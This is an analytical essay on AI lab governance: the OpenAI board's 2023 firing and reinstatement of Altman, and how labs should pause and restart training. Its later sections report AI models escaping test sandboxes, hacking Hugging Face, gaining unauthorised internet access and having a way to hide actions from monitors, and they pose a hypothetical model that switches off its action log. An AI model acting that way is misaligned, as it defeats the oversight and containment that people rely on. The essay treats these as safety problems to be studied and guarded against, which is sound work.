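The old board won some concessions by holding out for those few days. Altman's side had first wanted every director to resign, according to Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn't over just yet*. Instead, one director who had voted to dismiss him stayed, the departing directors had a say in choosing their successors, and the new board promised an independent investigation. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back in the deal, though Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

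### Sutskever changes sides

Sutskever had waited a year for the votes to remove Altman, but within three days of the firing he signed a letter demanding his own resignation. In testimony that Heath quoted, he said he withdrew his support for the dismissal because "I thought that OpenAI would be destroyed."

Sutskever told the lawyers that he had expected staff not to feel strongly either way about the decision. He stayed off the internet for most of the weekend and at first did not know that Microsoft was planning to take in OpenAI's staff, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

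Sutskever's friendships and money were also at stake. The Wall Street Journal reported that Brockman's wife had pleaded with him in tears at the office. Sutskever had officiated at the couple's wedding. His vested shares were worth about $4 billion at the time, and he testified that he had not been worried about losing them. Nobody can verify that, but it would have been easier for someone who cared mostly about the shares not to move against Altman at all.

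He doesn't seem to have changed his mind about Altman. In May 2026 he told the jury that Altman's conduct had not been "conducive to any grand goal", including building safe AI. He still distrusted Altman but voted to reinstate him because he thought the alternative was worse. He may have sincerely preferred OpenAI under Altman to no OpenAI, so this was not necessarily preference falsification. But colleagues who saw his name on the letter could easily have concluded that he had withdrawn the accusations.

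Three of the four remaining directors still supported the dismissal, so they kept their majority after Sutskever changed sides. But they lost the support of their best-known scientist, who had also written their evidence. In Asch's experiments, subjects conformed more after an ally joined the majority than after an ally left the room. On Monday morning Murati told a Microsoft executive that the board seemed close to resigning and that Sutskever had signed the petition.

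### Counting the signatures

The letter gained most of its signatures in less than a day. The journalist Kara Swisher posted an early count on Monday morning, and the New York Times later published a copy with the names.

| When | Signatures | Size of staff | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday morning | 505 | 700 | 72% | Swisher |
| Monday, hour unclear | 702 | About 770 | 91% | New York Times copy |
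| Mid-afternoon on Monday | Not given | "700-plus" | More than 95% | Platformer |
| Monday evening | More than 730 | About 770 | About 95% | Other press reports |
| Within days | More than 750 | Not given | Not given | Field |

The 72% and 95% figures are based on different staff totals. If both used 770, the first would be 66%. It is also unclear whether the staff totals include people on leave or those who had just resigned.

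Outsiders noticed that one small group had signed the staff letter at a low rate. Ten people had published an OpenAI paper in May 2023 on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, and nine of them still worked there in November. When the letter had 702 signatures, only five of the nine had signed. If employees had signed at random, five or fewer of a group of nine would have signed about once in 190 times. But whoever noticed this may have looked at several groups first, and people who work together may also decide together. Not signing also did not mean backing the board, since Jan Leike, one of the four who had not signed, wrote publicly that the directors should resign.

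### Why nearly everyone signed

**Loyalty and sincere disagreement** explain the speed of the first reactions. Three senior researchers resigned on Friday night, before there was a letter to sign or an offer from Microsoft. Altman had said in an interview that he approved every hire himself, so the staff may well have shared his outlook. Employees who didn't admire Altman could still object to the board's methods, and the letter's complaint was partly about the process.

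But Murati, Sutskever and Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, all testified that they signed for reasons other than trust in Altman. Murati, who signed first, said he had undermined her and sown distrust among executives. Campbell told the jury she signed because she feared that staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. Lawyers chose these witnesses for what they would say, so their testimony doesn't show how common such reasons were among the other 700 or so signers.

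**The share sale** gave some employees a large financial reason to sign. Investors led by Thrive Capital had been about to buy shares from staff at a valuation of $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. If money were the main motive, people with many vested shares should have signed sooner and at a higher rate than new colleagues, but nobody has published signatures by shareholding. OpenAI had only about 375 employees at the start of 2023, so roughly half of the staff had been there for less than a year and probably had little to sell. The sale alone can't explain why 95% of staff signed, although the people with the most to lose may have done most of the organising.

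**Fear of collapse** could have persuaded even employees who agreed with the board. Suppose an engineer values working at OpenAI under a new chief executive at 60 points, working at Microsoft at 40, and staying at an OpenAI that everyone else has left at 10. If q is the chance that the others leave, staying is worth

60 × (1 − q) + 10 × q = 60 − 50q

Once she thinks that chance is above 40%, she is better off going with them. Every new signature raises her estimate, as in the threshold model, and she gives up much less by signing than by leaving. A staff of such engineers could all leave even though each of them would have preferred the company to continue under the new chief executive.

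**The board's silence** strengthened each of the other motives. Staff had one vague sentence from the directors and a statement from Lightcap that seemed to clear Altman. According to McCauley's testimony, covered by the local news site Piedmont Exedra, they also had reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Nadella told the court he had never got clarity about the board's reasons either. But Sutskever and Murati knew the reasons better than anyone, because they had supplied much of the evidence, and both signed, so silence can't explain their signatures. A fuller statement might therefore have persuaded fewer people than the board's critics suppose.

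**Pressure from colleagues** is harder to measure. Business Insider reported in December 2023 that long-serving employees with a lot of equity had written the letter and phoned others late on Sunday night to urge them to sign. One employee told the publication that nobody had really wanted to work for Microsoft. Toner said on a podcast in 2024 that staff were afraid to go against Altman because they had seen him retaliate. She had a reason to favor that explanation, since the staff had helped push her off the board.

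Another employee said on X that half the company had signed between two and three in the morning, and argued that peer pressure could not explain this. Enthusiasm would produce such a rush, but so would a round of phone calls. The pressure to sign also grew as the list got longer. When the list had 505 names, about 265 employees had not signed. By Monday evening fewer than 40 had not, and anyone with the list could work out who they were. If Altman returned, they would be working for him. The last hundred signatures are therefore much weaker evidence of support than the first hundred.

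The evidence shows that loyalty to Altman was not necessary for someone to sign, that the share sale was not sufficient, and that people who knew the board's reasons signed anyway. We can't tell from it how many ordinary employees signed from conviction and how many signed because everyone else was signing. None of the three tests in the earlier diagnostic table took place: the answers were not anonymous, nobody published private opinions, and the board did not share its evidence. On Monday, Shear could have asked someone outside the company to run a sealed poll asking employees only whether they would stay without Altman if most colleagues stayed too. A large "yes" vote would have shown that the threat to leave depended on fear that the company would collapse, and publishing the result might have reduced that fear.

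Nobody knows how many people would have left, because the board gave way before anyone had to. Microsoft took the possibility seriously. Heath describes text messages with Altman and Nadella in which Lightcap estimated that paying employees for their OpenAI shares would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's included.

### Whether the board should have taken him back

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. It concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Trust between the board and Altman had broken down, the firm found, and the decision to remove him had not come from worries about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's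 finances. The review also found that the directors had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry, advance warning to important stakeholders or a chance for Altman to answer their concerns.

These findings and Sutskever's testimony support the case for reversal. According to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*, he criticised the other directors for rushing, being inexperienced and accepting "legal advice that wasn't very good". A board that has not checked its evidence should be willing to reopen its decision. The practical argument is even stronger. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, the nonprofit would have controlled a company with hardly any researchers, while the same people built the same technology under an ordinary corporate board.

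The investigation has its own weaknesses. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw it, had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back, and Altman had earlier proposed Taylor as a director. McCauley testified that she had doubted whether Taylor could be impartial. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to question either man's independence. OpenAI published only a summary, so outsiders can't see how WilmerHale dealt with each of the six incidents. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director with close ties to Musk, complained in court that the investigators had not told the public what really happened (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*).

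Safety may still have played a part in the decision, despite the finding that it was not the reason. Four of McCauley's six incidents concerned safety reviews or the lack of a safety expert on the board. The directors may have concluded that they could not rely on what Altman told them about safety, even if they did not disagree with him about whether any particular model was dangerous. A board that meets a few times a year and depends on the chief executive for information can't do its job if it can't trust what he tells it.

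In an article for The Economist in May 2024, Toner and McCauley wrote that OpenAI's experience had convinced them that companies' self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit. OpenAI had designed its nonprofit board to put the mission above investors' money, but the first time the board used its power to fire the chief executive, he was reinstated in five days. Nadella denied demanding Altman's return and said Microsoft had only made suggestions about new directors. But WIRED reported that he acknowledged that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 candidates and had vetoed at least two.

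Both sides can cite what followed. Murati said that Altman kept avoiding controversial decisions and telling people what they wanted to hear. Campbell worried that the new directors had less safety experience than the old ones. Taylor, who became the board's chairman, testified that Altman had been forthright with him and exceeded his expectations.

The reversal would count as a correction only if it rested on something new about the danger. Between Friday and Tuesday the directors learned nothing new about Altman's honesty. They learned that dismissing him could destroy the company, and they might have voted differently had they known that on Thursday. But their opponents had created that risk by threatening to leave. If a board gives way whenever enough employees do this, the employees have a veto over it, and many of OpenAI's employees had a great deal of money at stake. By Monday night,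 taking Altman back on negotiated terms was probably the least harmful choice left, but it was a capitulation on the board's original question of whether it could trust its chief executive.

### Market Basket

Staff of a supermarket chain had forced a similar reversal nine years earlier, though they had no shares to sell and no rival employer waiting to hire them. Market Basket was a family-owned company in New England with about 25,000 employees. In June 2014 its board, which a rival branch of the family controlled, dismissed the company's president, Arthur T. Demoulas. Workers admired Demoulas for the company's profit-sharing plan and low prices. In July warehouse staff and drivers stopped delivering food, managers joined the protest, and customers boycotted the stores. The company dismissed eight of the organisers, but the protest continued. In late August the rival shareholders agreed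 to sell Demoulas their 50.5% stake for more than $1.5 billion.

Market Basket workers gave a dismissed boss near-unanimous support without a pending windfall, which makes loyalty a more believable explanation of OpenAI's letter. They also gave stronger evidence of their feelings, because they stopped work for about six weeks and many lost pay, while OpenAI's employees only had to sign. The Market Basket dispute ended with a buyout of the controlling shareholders, which could not happen at OpenAI because a nonprofit has none.

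Market Basket's board removed Demoulas again in 2025, and this time the stores stayed open. In May it put him and several of his allies on paid leave and said it was investigating a report that he was planning to disrupt the business. Executives who already knew the company took over. The board dismissed him in September, after mediation failed. His three sisters, who together held a majority of the shares, supported the board, and much of the staff had changed since 2014, so the slower procedure doesn't fully explain why the stores stayed open. But it gave employees more than three months to see that the company could run without him before the board dismissed him.

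### What to settle before the vote

OpenAI's directors hurried to fire Altman because they expected him to use all his resources to stop them. Platformer argued that they were right to expect this, but that their haste created the conditions for his return. A board can do some, but not all, of its preparation without alerting the chief executive.

The directors needed two or three incidents that they could describe publicly in plain words and that would remain credible if denied. The claim about GPT-4 Turbo was a good candidate, because Kwon could have confirmed or denied it in one conversation, ideally with an outside lawyer asking the questions. If he had confirmed that he never gave the advice attributed to him, the board could have said so on Friday. Witnesses have to know beforehand that they may be named, and lawyers will worry about defamation, so the statement should be short and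 factual.

Publishing such reasons would probably have made it much harder for Lightcap to tell staff that the matter was only a breakdown in communication. It might also have slowed the signing among employees who were undecided on Saturday. But it would have done little to reassure people who feared the company would collapse. Platformer judged at the time that the board could not have beaten Altman even with a good explanation. If Kwon had contradicted the memo, the directors would have learned before the vote that part of their case was wrong.

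The board named Murati interim chief executive without first getting her agreement to defend its decision. Toner testified that Murati did not want to stay on unless the board could make the decision look legitimate, while Toner thought Murati was the person who had to do that. Toner said Murati had been watching for the wind and "didn't realize that she was the wind". In Murati's account, as reported by Robertson and colleagues, the board had not followed a process people could trust and had not been open about the dismissal.

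The directors should have shown her the final statement on Thursday and asked whether she would read it to staff, say that she had raised some of the concerns herself, and serve for at least six months. Her agreement would probably have made more difference than any other preparation, because she would have backed the board instead of being the first to sign the letter, and OpenAI would not have had a third chief executive in three days. If she had said no, the board should have waited until it had someone else. An outsider like Shear is a poor substitute, and Bloomberg reported that he was soon threatening to leave unless the board gave him evidence for its decision.

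**Talks with companies that could hire the staff.** Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power, had a licence to its technology and could afford to hire everyone. A board in that position can have two directors phone the partner while others tell the chief executive he is being removed. The directors should have the evidence ready to send and a specific request, such as a promise not to recruit staff for 30 days. The board can't ask for the partner's approval a week ahead, because the partner may tell the chief executive. Nadella might well have refused such a request, but he had no explanation to weigh against the risk to Microsoft's investment. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports his testimony that he sought clarity from the board while preparing to hire OpenAI's staff.

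The board also needed to speak to senior researchers within the hour and tell employees that it wanted the share sale to go ahead, though it could not promise that Thrive would still buy. These talks would probably have slowed the revolt, but they might not have stopped it, since Altman could have started a new company with other investors. Waiting until the sale was complete would have removed the employees' grievance about the sale, but investors would then have bought shares without knowing that the board was about to dismiss the chief executive.

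Before voting, each director should write down what would change their mind and read it to the others. A director might name proof that the main evidence is false, or a threat by most of the staff to leave. If Sutskever had named the staff threat on Thursday, the other three would have known that their majority might not last the weekend. They could then have planned for a revolt or decided against firing Altman.

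Directors also need their own lawyer, one agreed spokesperson, and a rule that nobody announces a change of position before telling the other directors. One of them has to stay online and tell the others what staff are hearing. These measures might not have kept Sutskever's vote, given what he believed about the company's survival, but they could have given the board a chance to negotiate while it still looked united, before he signed the letter.

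All of this takes time, and time brings a risk of leaks. Suppose the directors value a dismissal that lasts at 30 points and one that staff reverse, with most of the board losing their seats, at minus 40. Leaving the chief executive in place counts as zero. With a 40% chance of holding the decision, acting at once is worth

0.4 × 30 − 0.6 × 40 = −12

so they would do better not to act. If a week's preparation raises the chance to 65%, acting is worth 5.5 points. But if there is also a 20% chance that the plan leaks during the week, at a cost of 20 points, the total falls to

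0.8 × 5.5 − 0.2 × 20 = 0.4

On these invented figures, preparation only just makes the attempt worthwhile. A board facing such odds should look for a less drastic step. OpenAI's directors could have put Altman on paid leave for a few weeks while an outside lawyer questioned the people named in the memo. He might have fought that just as hard, and investors would still have been alarmed. But employees would have had less reason to think on the first night that they must choose between Altman and the company, and the directors could have ended the leave without saying they had been wrong.

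## Pausing work and deciding when to restart

A pause in training is temporary, and a lab can end it without admitting that anyone was wrong. It gives the lab time to find out how bad a problem is. Pausing is therefore easier than canceling the model, but also easier to reverse.

### Why a pause gets harder to hold

Everyone at the lab can see the disruption a pause causes. The release date slips, researchers wait for computers they aren't allowed to use, and the finance team can calculate how much each day costs. But if the pause prevents an accident, nobody can see that it did. After ten days without an incident, people who thought the pause was unnecessary consider those days wasted, and the people who ordered it can't prove them wrong.

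When one lab pauses, its rivals usually keep working. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises OpenAI's argument that a lab holding back alone can lose ground, and that choosing to hold back would be easier if competitors followed the same rules. The US government offered no such rules in September, during OpenAI's second pause of the year. President Trump told reporters that the country was not going to be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

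The pressure to restart can peak just when the case for finishing is strongest. Suppose a lab stops training for 20 days to install better monitoring, at a cost of $4 million a day. The monitoring cuts the chance of a $5 billion accident from 3% to 1%, which is worth

(0.03 − 0.01) × $5 billion = $100 million

The pause costs $80 million and the safeguard is worth $100 million, so the pause is worth ordering. By day 15, the lab has spent $60 million that it can't get back, and people have had 15 days to grow tired of waiting. But finishing takes only five more days and $20 million, and the lab still gets the full $100 million benefit. If the engineers instead report on day 15 that they need another 30 days, finishing would cost $120 million, more than the safeguard is worth, and the lab should look for a cheaper safeguard or restart without this one.

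If a lab has promised only to resume when it feels confident, nobody can tell how much work is left before the restart. The lab's confidence can also rise for bad reasons, such as a rival's launch or fading memories of the accident that led to the pause.

### OpenAI's two pauses in 2026

In July, OpenAI models taking an internal cybersecurity test got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. In September, an internal OpenAI research model briefly gained limited internet access that it was not supposed to have. OpenAI paused work after each incident.

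OpenAI described the summer pause on 18 August, and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) added detail eight days later. Condon reported the announcement of the September pause. BNN Bloomberg and KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* carried two versions of a Reuters report on the restart.

| | Summer pause | September pause |
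|---|---|---|
| Length | Two weeks, on dates OpenAI did not give | About 20 September to 1 October |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release | Training, evaluation and internal use of the most capable models |
| What continued | Smaller-scale training and evaluations | By implication, work on less capable models |
| Who decided | OpenAI did not say | Press reports name only the company |
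| Stated condition for restarting | Monitoring, alignment and security that stay ahead of the risks | Confidence that additional safeguards are in place |
| Work done meanwhile | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring, more alignment training | Offline environments, and a search for ways out of them |
| Disclosure | 18 August, when the two weeks were already over | Pause announced on 25 September, restart on 23 October |

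In the summer, straight after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided workload by workload what could resume, moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first. When OpenAI announced the pause, its largest planned reinforcement learning run and many workloads involving Astra, the model it thought might have critical hacking abilities, were still on hold. The only training mentioned in the post is reinforcement learning, so earlier stages of training may have continued throughout.

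The new safeguards cost money even after the pause. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored, and said the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

OpenAI had already restarted cybersecurity tests too early once that July. On 5 July, two weeks before it discovered the break-in, its security team responded to an outage, fixed the faults it knew about and let the tests resume. Another team had seen signs of unauthorised behaviour in late May, but the leaders handling the outage did not know what those signs meant. By 8 July, models again had internet access they should not have had. The staff had repaired the failed service without finding out why it failed, and no rule required them to find out. OpenAI later promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve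 restarting it.

OpenAI went further in September. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes keeping frontier training and evaluation offline and using its strongest models to attack the barriers around them. BNN Bloomberg reported that these attacks exposed previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. The attacks also exposed a serious weakness in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. OpenAI told Brotli's developers, who released a fix, so the pause also made some other companies safer.

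The public record of the September pause is confusing on both dates and reasons. KSL dates the incident to 2 September, while other accounts date it to about 20 September. A dropped zero would explain the difference. If the earlier date is right, OpenAI waited more than two weeks before it paused. OpenAI announced the pause within hours of disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites over the summer, so readers could easily have thought that behavior was the reason. A month later, the company gave the research model's internet access as the reason.

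### Were the restarts corrections?

The summer restart looks like a correction, though an incomplete one, if the test is whether the people who made the decision had learned something about the danger. The new safeguards were relevant to what had gone wrong. OpenAI tested its new monitoring on records of the July incident and concluded that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. OpenAI also kept its largest run on hold, which a company simply giving in to commercial pressure would probably not have done.

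OpenAI said in August that it had only started to implement some of the new security requirements. About a month later, a research model got onto the internet again. Either the new barriers had a gap or they did not yet cover that model, and in both cases the conditions for resuming work were incomplete.

The evidence for the September restart is better, because OpenAI attacked its own defences before relying on them and removed all internet access from frontier training. Repairing each flaw makes escape harder, but continuing to find new ones suggests that more remain. OpenAI therefore needed a measure of when it had searched enough, and the condition it announced in September didn't include one.

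Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI set a standard before it saw the test results or decided afterwards that the results were good enough. They also don't know who approved either restart or whether anyone objected. They learned of the October restart 22 days later, and until then a regulator, journalist or worried customer would have assumed that training was still paused. Training resumed on the day news broke of OpenAI's three dismissals. Nothing published connects the two events, but outsiders couldn't ask about a connection at the time because they didn't know training had resumed.

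Independent experts examined the July incident. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the security company CrowdStrike checked its main findings and that METR and Redwood Research assessed the models' behaviour. Their task was to explain what had happened, not to judge whether training could safely resume. In a separate review, METR and Redwood found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed.

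### How others read the pauses

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, described the summer pause as a halt to frontier training and a shift of resources towards safety. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* called it narrower than the word "pause" implies, and Fortune (2026) wrote that OpenAI had paused "some aspects" of training. The narrower description fits OpenAI's own post better. Altman defended the decision, saying that "getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum".

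In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) wrote that he was very glad OpenAI was deliberately slowing down. But he would not have been willing to help resume work on more capable models there without assurances far beyond what the company had made public. The August announcement, which came later, supplied some of what he wanted, but not an outside check.

Senator Bernie Sanders thought the labs should already have stopped. In a letter that Mowshowitz reproduced, he reminded OpenAI of its 2025 promise that, if a model reached a critical level of ability, it would "halt further development" until strong safeguards were in place. OpenAI let some Astra training continue if the training met the new security requirements, so whether the company kept its promise depends on how good those safeguards were.

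A more cynical reading is that OpenAI gave up little by pausing. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, noted in mid-September that Altman was discussing a voluntary pause with rival labs while OpenAI was short of computing power. The company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because demand for Astra was so high. Chips that aren't training a model can serve customers, so a lab gives up less by pausing during a shortage. This doesn't show why OpenAI paused, and the move to new environments was expensive regardless of how the chips were used. But a pause during a shortage is weaker evidence of what a lab would give up for safety.

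The researcher Geoffrey Irving made a stronger argument for stopping. He argued that the situation had become so dangerous that a lab should stop in its own interest, and that one lab's stopping would make it easier for others to follow. Labs often describe themselves instead as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, where each would like everyone to stop but gains by continuing whatever the others do. Mowshowitz quoted Irving's argument without fully accepting it.

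Anthropic's behaviour fits his prediction but doesn't prove it. Two weeks after OpenAI announced its pause, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had paused some training too. But it had its own reasons to pause. According to *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026), Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to other systems during tests, after staff accidentally gave them an internet connection.

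### The biologists who stopped in 1974

Biologists persuaded their field to pause some experiments in the 1970s. Early that decade, they learned to join DNA from one organism to the DNA of another. Some worried that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974, eleven scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would have joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria.

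The letter's condition for resuming was nearly as vague as OpenAI's. Scientists were to wait until they had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to contain them. But the letter also called for an international meeting early the next year, so everyone knew roughly when they would have to review the decision.

Berg later recalled that laboratories everywhere had observed the moratorium, and they had several reasons to. The signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had invented a key technique and were giving up work in which they were well placed to beat their competitors. The ban was narrow and likely to be short, so most biologists lost little. Few laboratories could yet do the experiments, and those few depended on public grants and the signatories' good opinion. A biologist who cheated would also have gained little, because the reward for such work came from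 publishing it, which would have revealed the breach.

In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They replaced the moratorium with graded rules. They estimated the risk of each type of experiment and matched precautions to it, from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories with airlocks and showers. Riskier work also had to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments, such as those using DNA from highly dangerous microbes, remained off limits. The US National Institutes of Health turned this scheme into formal guidelines in 1976.

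The scientists at Asilomar reached agreement under some pressure. On the last evening, lawyers warned them that they could be liable for accidents, and many of them feared that politicians would write harsher rules if biologists wrote none. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted the moratorium to end without such rules. Nearly everyone else voted for the organisers' statement.

The attendees had little new evidence about how dangerous the experiments were, but they still had good reason to lift the moratorium because they tied each experiment to a safeguard. An experiment had to wait if its safeguard did not yet exist. Researchers did not produce a weakened strain of bacteria that the government would approve for the riskier work until 1976.

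No known illness has come from these experiments, and the authorities relaxed the rules within a few years. The precautions may have worked, or the danger may have been small all along.

AI labs would find the biologists' moratorium harder to copy. A moratorium that everyone joins gives nobody a lead, but OpenAI paused while most of its competitors' work continued. OpenAI also stopped work on the models its business depends on, while the biologists postponed a few experiments. A company can train a model in secret and profit from it without publishing anything, so other labs might never detect a breach. Weakened bacteria were still useful for research, but the skill that makes a model dangerous, such as finding flaws in software, is often what customers want to buy.

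Labs can still restart work in stages, as OpenAI partly did when it resumed small runs before large ones. They can also set the review date when they announce the pause.

### A pause order

A lab should write its pause order on the first day of the pause, while people still agree on why they stopped. The order should state the scope of the pause, who is responsible for it, measurable conditions for restarting, a review date, who must sign off on the restart, and what the lab will publish.

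Suppose a lab is training a model to manage companies' servers. On 3 March, staff discover that in 4 of 2,000 practice tasks the model switched off the log of its actions.

| Part of the order | What the lab writes |
|---|---|
| Scope | All reinforcement learning on this model stops, and so does internal use of it with tools. Offline safety tests, smaller models and customer services continue. |
| Owner | The head of safety, who may move up to 40 engineers onto the repair and reports to the board's safety committee every week |
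| Restart conditions | 1. Engineers can explain the four cases and reproduce at least one. 2. The repaired model leaves the log on in 3,000 new tasks of the same kind. 3. The monitoring system catches all of 300 staged attempts to switch the log off. 4. An outside evaluator repeats the second and third tests with its own tasks. |
| Review date | 17 March, then every two weeks |
| Signatures | The heads of safety and security, and one member of the board's safety committee. Anyone who refuses must give written reasons within two days. |
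| Publication | The scope and conditions within three days of the pause. The results, signatures and any dissent within three days of the restart. Details that would help an attacker stay private until the lab has fixed the flaw. |

The lab chose 3,000 tasks because the fault is rare. The model misbehaved in 0.2% of tasks, so the chance that an unrepaired model would pass a test of 500 tasks is

0.998⁵⁰⁰ = 0.37

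If the team could run that test three times and count only the best result, a model with the same fault would pass 75% of the time. With 3,000 tasks, the chance of passing in one attempt falls to about 0.25%. The order should therefore specify how many attempts the team gets and require a new repair after each failure.

These figures depend on the model behaving in the test as it would in training, and it may not if it can recognise a test. That is one reason to require an explanation of the original cases as well as a good score. OpenAI took a related step after it paused internal use of a model built for long tasks, turning the model's past failures into new tests. The outside evaluator's part would take extra days, but it would have settled the question METR and Redwood left open in October.

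The head of product should not approve the restart, because that person is held responsible for the delay. The product team should still see the restart conditions on the first day of the pause and be able to argue that one of them is pointless or impossible to meet.

By 17 March, the engineers have explained the fault and the monitoring has passed, but the repaired model has switched off its log once in 3,000 tasks. The head of product points out that this is a sixth of the original rate. After two weeks, most people in the room would like this improvement to be enough to restart, but the order keeps training paused until the model passes.

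The lab may still change a condition, but only if it publishes its reason and gets the same signatures that a restart requires. If the engineers find that the one task had instructed the model to turn off the log, they have learned something about the danger, and the signatories can reasonably discount that result.

### Should a pause lapse or continue?

The lab also has to decide what happens on the review date if the reviewers don't reach a clear decision. The pause can end unless the reviewers renew it, or continue until they lift it. This choice matters because reviews often end this way, when a test is late, a member is absent or the vote is tied.

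Suppose the reviewers vote to continue the pause 50% of the time, vote to lift it 20% of the time, and reach no decision 30% of the time. A pause that lapses by default survives four reviews with a probability of

0.5⁴ = 0.06

One that continues by default survives them with a probability of

0.8⁴ = 0.41

The people and the evidence are the same in both cases.

If a pause ends automatically unless it is renewed, its supporters have to keep giving reasons for it. This keeps the pause from dragging on because nobody wants the blame for ending it, which matters if the model could do a lot of good or if the first alarm was weak. But a manager who wants to restart can stall by assigning too few engineers to the tests and waiting for the deadline. When the pause continues by default, people who oppose the model for other reasons can stall by repeatedly asking for one more test.

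Labs can set a different default for each stage of a pause. An emergency pause that staff order on thin evidence should lapse after perhaps three days unless a senior person confirms it. Engineers will hesitate to stop a run over a doubtful alarm if they know that only the board can restart it. Once someone senior has reviewed the evidence and signed a full order, the pause should continue until the model meets the conditions for restarting, because by then the lab has good reason to think the danger is real.

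To keep a confirmed pause from continuing indefinitely, the pause order can have the board's safety committee take over from the owner if the team misses two review dates in a row. The committee asks how much work remains and what it would achieve, then gives the team more engineers, replaces a condition that nobody can meet, or cancels the run.

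## Written commitments and outside authority

The people who write a pause order can usually rewrite it, and they are most likely to want to when the pressure is worst. A lab can make the order harder to rewrite by publicly promising what it will do, or by giving someone outside the lab the power to stop it.

### When a promise binds

Precommitment means limiting your own later choices because you expect to be tempted. In Homer's story, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The economist Thomas Schelling showed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a commitment can also influence other people, if they can see it and backing out would leave the person who made it worse off.

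A lab's promise therefore binds only if outsiders can see the lab break it and the lab loses more by breaking it than it gains. Suppose a lab has promised not to release a model before an outside test, and releasing it now would earn an extra $120 million. If the lab quietly skips the test, there is a 50% chance that outsiders find out, which would cost it $150 million in lost contracts and staff. The expected cost is

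0.5 × $150 million = $75 million

so the lab breaks its promise. If an evaluator working inside the company raises the chance of discovery to 90%, the expected cost is $135 million and the lab keeps its word. But suppose it can also announce a revised policy the week before, at a cost of $30 million in bad press. It then revises the policy, releases the model and has broken nothing.

Labs have a good reason to keep the right to revise their commitments, because they may need to correct a mistake. One compromise is to let a lab tighten its policy at once but make it wait six months before weakening the policy, unless an outside reviewer agrees that the lab has learned something new about the danger. Anthropic has no such delay and only has to publish a new version of its policy by the day it takes effect.

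In an experiment published in 2010, Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account whose balance they would lose if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Only 11% accepted, but smokers who received the offer were about 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who did not. Company directors may also prefer promises they can break without penalty.

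### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) made the best-known promise of this kind in the first version of its safety framework, committing to pause training or delay new models whenever its ability to build stronger models outran its safety procedures. If other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, the company wrote, that did "not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The one exception was an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state whose reckless development was about to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, described the commitment to pause as perhaps the most notable part of the company's own policy.

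The next major version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. But it added a footnote that allowed the company to lower its requirements if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund called the rewrite the most significant update so far. The table compares the original policy with the version that took effect in July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

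| | September 2023 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic must pause or delay | Whenever its safety procedures fall behind its models | When it clearly leads in building a highly capable model, or when every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are weaker |
| If a careless rival is close behind | It must still pause, except in an extreme emergency | It "would strongly consider" pausing |
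| Rivals' models as an argument for going ahead | Anthropic rejects the argument | Anthropic can use it, but the board and an outside trust must approve if it plays a major role |
| Money | It will manage its finances so that it can afford a pause | No such promise |
| Who can change the policy | The board, after consulting the trust | The board, after consulting the trust |

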